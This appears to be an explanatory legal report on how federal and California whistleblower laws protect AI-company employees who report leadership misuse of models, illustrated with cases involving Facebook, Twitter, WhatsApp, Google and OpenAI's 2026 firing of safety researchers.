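| Subject of the report | A possible violation of securities law | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or fraud against shareholders |
| Recipient | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | A supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate, a federal agency or Congress |
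| How to claim | Sue in federal court | Complain to OSHA, then sue if there is no final decision after 180 days |
| Deadline | Six years from the retaliation, or three from learning the key facts | 180 days from learning of the retaliation |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Single, with interest |
| Other remedies | Reinstatement and legal costs | Reinstatement, legal costs and other losses, such as emotional distress |
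| Forced arbitration | Appeals courts have allowed it | Banned |

The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline is easy to miss. An engineer fired on 10 February 2027 has until 9 August to complain to OSHA, part of the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank allows much longer, but it is unclear from its wording which of its two time limits applies, so it is safer to sue within three years.

### How the Supreme Court has read the two laws

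Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. SEC rules now require that information to be in writing.

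An employee who is fired before reporting to the SEC can lose the doubled back pay available under Dodd-Frank. In 2017 a jury found that Bio-Rad, a California maker of laboratory equipment, had fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, for reporting suspected bribery to the board's audit committee. The jury awarded him $2.96 million in back pay, which the judge doubled under Dodd-Frank. Wadler lost the doubling on appeal because he had not gone to the SEC before Bio-Rad fired him.

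Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports like those of Somers and Wadler, but generally only at reporting companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of a reporting company's contractors. Two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds had alleged that their employers punished them for raising concerns about fraud. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no staff, so only contractors' employees were in a position to notice a fraud. Several lower courts have since limited the ruling to cases where the contractor's work for a reporting company is connected to the alleged fraud.

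*Murray v. UBS* (2024) made Sarbanes-Oxley claims easier to prove. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said traders had pressed him to slant his reports in their favour. UBS fired him after he complained to his supervisor. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. He had to show that his complaint contributed to the dismissal, and UBS then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. But in 2025, 13 years after UBS fired him, an appeals court threw out his verdict of about $900,000 because of the trial judge's instructions to the jury.

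The employer's burden matters because companies often have another explanation for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Under Sarbanes-Oxley's standard, an employee in her position would have to show that a protected report played a part in the dismissal, but would not have to disprove the company's reason.

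The SEC can bring its own case against an employer that retaliates, but of the four agencies GAO compared, it lists only OSHA as providing relief to the employee. An employee who wants their job or lost pay back under Dodd-Frank normally has to sue. Reporting anonymously can make that harder, because a company that does not know or suspect that an employee contacted the SEC cannot have fired them for it.

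### Reasonable belief

Under either law, an employee can be wrong and still be protected, but they must genuinely believe that the conduct broke a law the statute covers, and a reasonable person with the same training and information could believe it too. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim by two company lawyers who had told a superior that a possible fraud needed investigating. It held that employees do not have to cite a particular section of the law, or prove a fraud before suggesting that someone look into it.

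Reports about safety can still fail this test. Christian Nielsen, who worked on fire safety for the engineering company AECOM, complained that designs had gone out marked as reviewed without a proper review, and argued that this also deceived shareholders. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because the connection to shareholder fraud was too remote. An AI researcher who reports that a colleague skipped a safety test could lose for the same reason, however serious the danger.

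A report about money is more likely to be protected. Andrea Brown, a communications director at the defence company Lockheed Martin, reported that a vice president was pursuing affairs with soldiers through a company pen-pal programme and charging the costs as business expenses. The federal appeals court in Denver upheld her claim in 2013, holding that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail and wire fraud even when the fraud isn't aimed at shareholders. Some judges elsewhere have required a connection with shareholders, so it is safer for an employee to mention one if it exists.

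### A report that never mentions investors

Suppose an engineer at a listed AI developer writes to a manager, "The chief executive is running our unreleased model at night for a political campaign, and I think it's dangerous." In version A, the company has promised nothing. Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not protect the engineer from retaliation for this email. The email describes an abuse of power and a danger to the public, but not fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, so it has the same weakness as Nielsen's complaint.

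In version B, the engineer could add, "Our annual report states that nobody can run this model alone." The email still doesn't mention investors, but it identifies a false statement in a document written for them. The engineer would have a good argument that a reasonable person could see a possible securities violation.

In version C the engineer might write, "He told finance it was a safety test, and the computing time cost $5 million." A person who lies over email to obtain a company's property may have committed wire fraud, so Brown's case helps here. Sarbanes-Oxley could protect the engineer's email even though the victim is the company. Dodd-Frank is narrower because wire fraud alone is not a securities violation. If the engineer sends the same facts to the SEC, it would help to add that the company may have recorded the cost wrongly in its accounts.

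Leaving out such a sentence and explaining it later is risky. Judges look at what the employee believed and reported at the time, and a securities theory that first appears in a lawsuit may look like an afterthought. The sentence can be in everyday language, but it needs to state a fact that connects the misuse with a false statement, the company's money or its accounts.

### Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers

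Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company that has registered a class of shares under the Securities Exchange Act or must file regular reports with the SEC. For a company going public, coverage normally begins when its registration statement takes effect, usually the day before trading starts. Before Anthropic listed on 19 November, its staff generally had federal protection only if they had written to the SEC about a possible securities violation. They are now also protected when they report internally on a subject that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

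The law is less clear when an employee makes a report before the company lists and the company retaliates afterwards. Suppose an engineer warns a manager in September that a funding presentation is false, the company lists in November, and it fires the engineer in December. The statute forbids a reporting company to fire someone for such a report, and the company was a reporting company by December. Its lawyers would argue that the law did not protect the report when the engineer made it. Repeating the warning in writing after the listing would avoid much of this argument.

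OpenAI's confidential filing gives its staff no protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act's section on retaliation is worded more narrowly than a definition elsewhere in the Act, which includes companies that have filed a registration statement that has not yet taken effect. Even that definition would not cover OpenAI, because a confidential draft does not legally count as filed. Staff should gain protection when the registration statement takes effect, which OpenAI expects in 2027.

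Until then, OpenAI's staff can rely on Dodd-Frank if they report to the SEC first. If the company fired an engineer for writing to the SEC, the engineer could sue for double back pay. The engineer would have a weaker case if OpenAI fired them for telling a supervisor the same thing. Dodd-Frank can protect an SEC whistleblower from retaliation for a separate internal report, but only if another law within its scope protects that report. Sarbanes-Oxley is one such law, but it doesn't protect internal reports at a private company.

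OpenAI staff might try two other arguments. The first relies on *Lawson*, which could protect someone working on a contract for a listed customer who reports that customer's fraud, but it would not help someone who reports OpenAI's own chief executive. The second is that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers affiliates whose financial information appears in a reporting company's consolidated accounts. Microsoft has included its share of OpenAI's losses in its accounts, but it does not control OpenAI, and a court would probably read the provision as meant for companies under common control.

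xAI's staff gained protection when SpaceX went public in June. Google DeepMind's staff in the United States have it through Alphabet, but many of their colleagues work in London. Federal appeals courts have held that neither law's retaliation provisions apply to employment abroad, so those colleagues would have to rely mainly on British law.

### The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but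 did not disclose specific violations.

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it they deny leaking information about harder-to-monitor models to a news site, and say they do not believe their dealings with outside parties went beyond the mandates of their jobs.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI still writing its policies as the work went on. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing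 them.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't do so. Korbak and colleagues write that she accidentally opened a sensitive message because her inbox and the executive's appeared together, and that she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot check either account against the messages and documents involved.

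Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the representatives called the three dismissed employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

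OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. When messages disappear, a company may be unable to show what an employee disclosed, and the employee may be unable to show that it was harmless.

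### How the recipient decides protection

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) reports the view of Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He commented before the three fired researchers had given their account, and he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire them.

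The table applies this to an engineer in California who has an access log showing that the chief executive misused a model, and who reasonably believes the conduct broke the relevant laws.

| Recipient | If the developer is private | If the developer is listed |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, in writing | Dodd-Frank and California law | Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley and California law |
| Supervisor | California law | Sarbanes-Oxley and California law |
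| FTC | California law | Sarbanes-Oxley, if the report concerns a fraud it covers, and California law |
| California's attorney general | California law | California law |
| METR or another private safety group | Generally none | Generally none |
| Journalist | Generally none | Generally none |

The FTC has no law of its own against retaliation, but Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of wire fraud and certain other violations to any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency. An engineer at a listed developer who faces retaliation for reporting wire fraud to the FTC could therefore have a claim.

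Korbak's position shows that employees may get little protection from the fact that talking to an outside group was part of their job. If OpenAI authorised everything he told METR, he has a strong complaint about unfair treatment. But METR is not a regulator, and the company's permission does not make what he told METR a protected disclosure. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without a good reason, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

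Companies can reasonably argue for keeping it this way, because information about a model's architecture or a company's servers could help thieves or competitors, and a private group has no legal duty to guard it as a government agency does. The researchers argue that outside experts are essential because the people who build these systems can't make them safe alone, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. Legislators could address both concerns by protecting disclosures to an auditor the company has already appointed, within the scope of the audit.

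An employee who makes a different kind of report could have a retaliation claim even at OpenAI. According to Constantin, Casar's letter describes two employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Because OpenAI is private, neither federal law protects employees who give such warnings only to executives, but state law might.

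### What California adds

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers both private and public companies. It protects employees who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks a federal, state or local law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. California courts also let employees sue over firings that violate public policy, and Wadler kept $5 million in punitive damages on such a claim.

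Section 1102.5 suits misuse by company leaders better than either federal law because the violation doesn't have to involve securities. In version A, it protects an engineer who reasonably believes that the chief executive is using company computing power to make an illegal campaign contribution and tells a supervisor. It doesn't protect the engineer if the misuse breaks no law.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further for some employees. It covers companies that train very large models and protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or certain colleagues. The law also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and exclude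 officers and directors from briefings on reports that accuse them.

The danger must meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The law also covers only certain ways a model could cause that harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chief executive's use of a model to write campaign messages would not meet that definition, but removing the model's safeguards against helping to make weapons might.

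SB 53's employee provisions protect only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably cover a safety researcher but not an accountant who finds the chief executive's computing bills. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

That limit matters less when the company has broken SB 53, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of state law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a risk framework that covers their internal use of models, and it forbids them to make materially false statements about following it. In version B, that framework might include a promise of two-person approval. If the chief executive ignores that promise, the accountant could report a suspected violation of SB 53 to a supervisor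 and be protected, even at a private company.

The three fired researchers could also bring claims under SB 53 if evidence showed that internal warnings contributed to their dismissal. Korbak investigated why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor, so he probably did the kind of work the law covers. He would still need to show that he warned a protected recipient about a catastrophic risk or a violation. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him over METR alone.

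Most other states' laws protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception, since its law also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Congress may weaken SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, not just AI.

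### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May. The bill would protect reports about any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and about a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report to their supervisors, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

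The bill would fill the gap for internal reports at private companies. In version B, an OpenAI engineer who told a supervisor about suspected securities fraud would have federal protection without also writing to the SEC. The same would be true of wire fraud in version C. Protection in version A would remain uncertain, because secret political work with a model is not necessarily a danger to safety, health or national security. But the bill also covers security lapses that could let someone obtain an advanced model by theft or other means, so an engineer could report a chief executive who copied an unreleased model to a campaign's computers.

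Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. The bill would also protect contractors and former employees, and companies could not use an employment contract to remove these rights or force a claim into arbitration. The U.S. Senate text also forbids blacklisting. One specialist told GAO that being shut out of an entire field can harm a whistleblower more than retaliation in one workplace. In AI, only a few companies build the most advanced models. But the bill mainly restrains an employer that warns other companies about a whistleblower, and it is less clear whether it would help against a rival that quietly declines to hire one.

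Employees could miss a filing deadline that the bill doesn't spell out. The bill allows up to six years to sue in some circumstances, but employees must first complain to the Labor Department. It sets no deadline of its own for that complaint and adopts the procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own limit of 180 days. Congress could fix the problem by writing a deadline into the bill.

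The bill would not pay awards or protect disclosures to METR, Redwood Research or the press. If OpenAI fired the three researchers only for what they told outside groups, the bill would not have protected them.

The Senate referred the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In August they were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposal. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

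## What happened when technology insiders tried these routes

Several technology insiders have complained to the SEC or the FTC about conduct other than ordinary financial fraud. The best known are Frances Haugen and Sarah Wynn-Williams of Facebook (now Meta), Peiter Zatko of Twitter, and Attaullah Baig of WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Neither agency appears to have brought a public case against a company over their allegations. None of the four reported a leader's misuse of an AI model, but they had to present troubling conduct as a breach of securities or consumer law, as an employee reporting such misuse would.

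### Frances Haugen and Facebook's internal research

Haugen, a data scientist, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers used them in at least eight complaints to the SEC, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents that September. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

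Each of Haugen's complaints covered one subject and compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research. The complaint about children was only five pages long, according to Just Security. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe his platform harmed children, but Haugen's lawyers cited research in which 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue were more likely to say the app helped. Zuckerberg had also phrased his answer as an opinion, which made it harder to prove misleading.

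Some of the contrasts were weaker than they looked. One internal study estimated that Facebook acted against about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. A Facebook vice president responded that the prevalence of hate speech, which Facebook defined as its share of what people viewed, was only 0.05%. Both figures could be right. To show that the company had lied, the lawyers needed a public claim about how much hate speech it removed.

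The complaint about Facebook's XCheck programme is the closest of the eight to misuse by leaders, because it concerned secret exceptions for powerful people. Facebook had said it enforced its rules equally, but an internal report stated that a select few users could break them "without any consequences", and that the company reviewed less than 10% of the content XCheck covered. Facebook said it had designed the system to add a step so that it could enforce its policies accurately.

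In February 2022 Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints, about misinformation on Covid-19 and climate change. According to Gizmodo, they argued that some investors would not want to invest in a company that handled such misinformation badly and misled people about it. That is a weak basis for materiality, since some investors' moral objections do not show that a reasonable investor would care.

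The SEC declined to say whether it was investigating. Facebook told investors that it had faced government investigations and requests over Haugen's allegations since September 2021. In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that FTC staff were examining whether her documents showed a breach of the company's 2019 privacy settlement. More than five years later, neither agency has announced a case based on her complaints. The SEC's usual five-year limit for seeking penalties has passed for anything Facebook said before she went public, unless the company agreed to extend it.

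Investors have got further in court. An Ohio public pension fund filed the case, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, on 12 November 2021, according to its lawyers at BLB&G. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but kept the claims about consistent enforcement of Facebook's rules and Instagram's effect on young people, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported. Those claims closely match two of Haugen's complaints. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the investors were asking to represent a wider class of shareholders.

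The largest payment came from a state case. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, weeks after Haugen testified, and many of them sued in 2023. On 26 August 2026 a judge approved a settlement of about $17 billion over claims that Meta had designed its platforms to addict young people and misrepresented the risks. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) counts 47 states in the settlement, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts 29. Haugen's documents gave the states an early account of what Meta knew, but the states also gathered their own evidence, so nobody can say how much she contributed to the result. She gets no SEC award from the settlement, because the SEC pays awards on related cases only after it has won a case of its own.

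Haugen left Facebook before she went public, so the company could not fire her. Her lawyer said that Dodd-Frank protected her from lawsuits, but the law protects reports to the SEC, and she had also given documents to a newspaper. Facebook does not appear to have sued her, so no court had to decide how far her protection extended. She has since campaigned for social media regulation and published a memoir.

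### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's existing FTC order

Zatko, a well-known hacker, joined Twitter as head of security in late 2020. The company fired him in January 2022, citing poor performance. That July the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, which also represented Haugen, sent his disclosure to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. It named the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, as well as the company.

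Zatko could allege that his company had violated an existing FTC order, a legal basis that Haugen's complaints mostly lacked. After hackers gained control of Twitter's systems at least twice, the FTC accused the company of weak security. In a 5–0 decision, it ordered Twitter to stop misleading users about security and to run a comprehensive security programme. The order became final in 2011. Senator Markey cited it when he urged regulators to act on Zatko's disclosure. PBS reported Zatko's allegations that Twitter had never complied with the order and had falsely claimed to have a strong security plan. Zatko also told the SEC that executives had misled investors about security and the number of fake accounts.

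Zatko's lawyers attached internal documents to his disclosure, and he could describe what he had seen as a senior executive. Twitter answered that outside auditors had checked its compliance and that Zatko had taken no part in that work. According to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, the disclosure stated that his staff, who knew the FTC matter well, had told him Twitter was not complying. A security chief who relied on colleagues' accounts would need their names and records to settle that dispute.

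In May 2022, six weeks before Zatko's disclosure, Twitter had already agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for security. It could face a penalty that large because the conduct violated the 2011 order. The settlement also replaced that order with a stricter one.

The FTC then investigated whether Twitter was meeting its obligations, but it is hard to tell how much Zatko's report contributed. The agency had a separate reason for concern after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and its senior privacy, security and compliance officers resigned within weeks. No public penalty has followed over what Zatko reported.

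That investigation did produce an example close to leadership misuse. In late 2022 Musk told staff to give outside writers extensive access to Twitter's internal records for a series of articles. Employees worried about users' private data and limited the writers' access. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that carrying out Musk's instructions would have violated the order. The employees could point to a binding rule about users' data without having to find a false promise or a deceived investor, and they stopped the conduct before it did harm.

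Zatko fared better than most. Twitter reportedly agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million for lost compensation, under a confidentiality agreement that left him free to complain to the government and testify to Congress. He testified that September and later worked on cybersecurity for the federal government. Musk cited Zatko's disclosure when he tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter, but he completed the deal before any trial.

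### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the severance agreement

Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, complained to the SEC in April 2024, nearly seven years after she left. Benzinga reported her allegation that the company had developed censorship tools to win favour with the Chinese Communist Party. She tied this to securities law by claiming that Meta had misled its shareholders. In a letter to Meta, Grassley (2025) listed that claim along with possible violations of the law against bribing foreign officials and misrepresentations to Congress.

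She also alleged that her severance agreement broke Rule 21F-17 by preventing her from collecting an SEC award. This claim resembles the 2024 OpenAI complaint, but the SEC has probably run out of time to penalise Meta for having her sign the agreement in 2017. A later attempt to enforce it could count as a new violation, but only if it impeded communication with the SEC.

Her memoir, *Careless People*, appeared in March 2025. Meta called its accusations against executives false and went to private arbitration. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that an emergency arbitrator temporarily stopped her from promoting the book, finding that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". In April she told a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China.

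According to the disclosures Grassley cited, Meta wanted $50,000 for each disparaging statement. Wynn-Williams had received $780,000 when she left, so 16 such statements would cost her more than the whole payment.

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court to lift the restrictions, which had by then lasted more than 15 months (PPC Land, 2026). In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) argues that Meta is punishing her for going to regulators and Congress as well as for the book. Meta could reply that it acted when the book came out, almost a year after she had approached the SEC, but her SEC complaint became public only days before the book did, so the timing does not settle what provoked the company. She also accuses Meta of putting her under surveillance (Ortutay, 2026).

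At a hearing that summer, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. No ruling appears to be public. Grassley (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives again in July. The SEC has announced nothing about the contract or the China allegations.

Her case shows the risk of both filing a tip and speaking publicly. Publishing the facts in a book can start a separate dispute, and the tip does not automatically protect the author. That dispute can use up the author's money long before the SEC decides whether to act.

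### Attaullah Baig and access to WhatsApp users' data

Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, alleges that a test of its defences showed that about 1,500 engineers could reach users' personal data without leaving a trace (Frank on Fraud, *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily*, 2025). He also alleges that WhatsApp failed to stop criminals from taking over accounts. He estimates that roughly 100,000 accounts were hacked each day in 2022 (Schneier, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, 2025).

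The access problem resembles those in the FTC's cases against Uber and Ring. Baig argued that Meta's failures breached its 2019 settlement with the FTC. He told his managers and Zuckerberg this and tipped off the SEC. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the tip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). He had also filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA. Meta says it fired him for poor performance and that the Labor Department dismissed his complaint.

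Baig sued under Sarbanes-Oxley in September 2025. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but let him try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosure. He had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud either. The judge also rejected his argument that weak security was a failure of internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. The judge in the SolarWinds case had rejected a similar one.

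The ruling shows that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect an employee's report just because it concerns a broken FTC order, even though that may be the easiest violation to prove to the FTC. Also filing with the SEC does not by itself secure protection, because Dodd-Frank covers only securities violations. Baig's internal reports would have been stronger if they had identified a false assurance about security or compliance in Meta's filings.

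By late October 2026, Meta was asking the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that he still had not shown that the managers behind the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. Telling the chief executive may therefore not be enough if other people made the decision to retaliate.

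In a related case, customers relied on whistleblowers to allege that Meta could read WhatsApp messages despite promising end-to-end encryption. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 because it gave too little detail about how the whistleblowers knew, as The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail* reports. She did not call the case frivolous, and she allowed the customers to refile.

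### Complaints from staff at AI companies

The closest known test involving an AI model is a complaint that a former Google employee made to the SEC in August 2025. It alleged that Google had helped an Israeli military contractor use its Gemini model, contrary to Google's published principles. According to the Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud staff in July 2024 to help Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The staff made suggestions and ran tests.

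At the time, Google's principles ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google had included these principles in federal filings, so the employee could argue that the company had misled investors. This case closely resembles version B, except that the model was used to help a customer rather than for an executive's private purposes.

Google denied any breach. It said it had given only standard help, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. That answer is incomplete, because $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage at the price the newspaper quotes for one of Google's video-tracking services, where the first 1,000 minutes are free and each further minute costs 15 cents. But the small sum makes it hard to show that investors would have cared. Alphabet's revenue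 in 2024 was about $350 billion, so the employee would need evidence of a wider practice or a serious risk to the company's business.

Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Staff can no longer use them to challenge similar work, though the removal does not excuse a false statement made before it. The SEC declined to comment on the complaint, and the former employee remains anonymous for fear of retaliation.

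Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, went directly to a California court. He says he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his allegation that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sued in June 2026 and now heads an AI safety think tank. The court would be ruling on his dismissal, so xAI might not have to change how it tests Grok even if he wins.

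No public evidence shows that an employee's tip prompted the FTC's investigation of AI developers. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to comment further, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

### Existing orders and published promises

The times in the table run from each complaint to December 2026.

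| Insider | Main legal argument | Known agency response | Other results | Time without a public SEC or FTC case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen | Internal research contradicted statements to investors and the public | FTC staff reportedly reviewed her documents | Senate hearing, investor lawsuit, state investigation | More than five years |
| Zatko | Twitter broke an FTC order and misled investors | FTC investigated compliance, though Musk's takeover was another reason | Senate hearing, role in Musk's dispute with Twitter | Over four years |
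| Wynn-Williams | Meta misled shareholders about China and used an unlawful contract | None | Senate hearing, arbitration, federal lawsuit | Over two and a half years |
| Baig | Security failures broke Meta's FTC settlement and SEC rules | None from the SEC or FTC | Retaliation lawsuit, dismissed with permission to refile | About two years |
| Former Google employee | Use of Gemini contradicted published principles | None | Press coverage | Over a year |

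Existing FTC orders seem to have mattered most to the agencies. They gave FTC staff a reason to look at Haugen's documents and a basis for questioning Twitter. An order also made Twitter's $150 million penalty possible, although no insider has publicly received credit for that case. Orders can also produce evidence without a whistleblower. In May 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of violating its privacy order, partly because an independent assessor required by the order had found gaps in the company's programme.

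That advantage does not yet extend to most AI development. Meta, Google and X (formerly Twitter) have accepted FTC orders about users' privacy. An executive at one of these companies who fed people's private messages into an unreleased model might break an order even in version A. The orders would be much less useful if the model used no personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to be under any FTC order about who can run their models.

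Private investors have so far had more success using a company's published promises against it than insiders who went to the SEC. The judge in the Ohio pension fund's case let the claim about equal enforcement continue, and the XCheck documents are direct evidence against such a promise. But private investors sue to recover losses, so they might never sue over an executive's secret project that left the share price unchanged.

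### How much the public cases can prove

Five complaints are far too few to estimate an employee's chance of success. They are also unrepresentative, because they became known through leaks, lawsuits or the whistleblowers' own decision to speak. The SEC normally withholds the company's name when it pays an award, so a tip about the misuse of a company's technology could have led to a settlement without the public knowing that an insider had started the case.

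The lack of public cases is some evidence that regulators decided not to act on Haugen's and Zatko's allegations, which were famous and came with documents, because they have had years to do so. The SEC may have found that the statements were not false or not material, or it may have preferred easier cases. Baig and the former Google employee have waited no longer than a difficult investigation ordinarily takes.

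Some of the clearest changes came without an order from any agency. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in September 2021, two weeks after the first articles based on Haugen's documents. OpenAI released former staff from its non-disparagement terms in 2024, before the lawyers' letter to the SEC. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Microsoft's cloud services were storing phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Washington Post reported that Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut off a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense from some services because Microsoft's terms forbid such surveillance. Microsoft could stop that use within weeks because it controlled the technology and its leaders were willing to enforce their rules against a customer.
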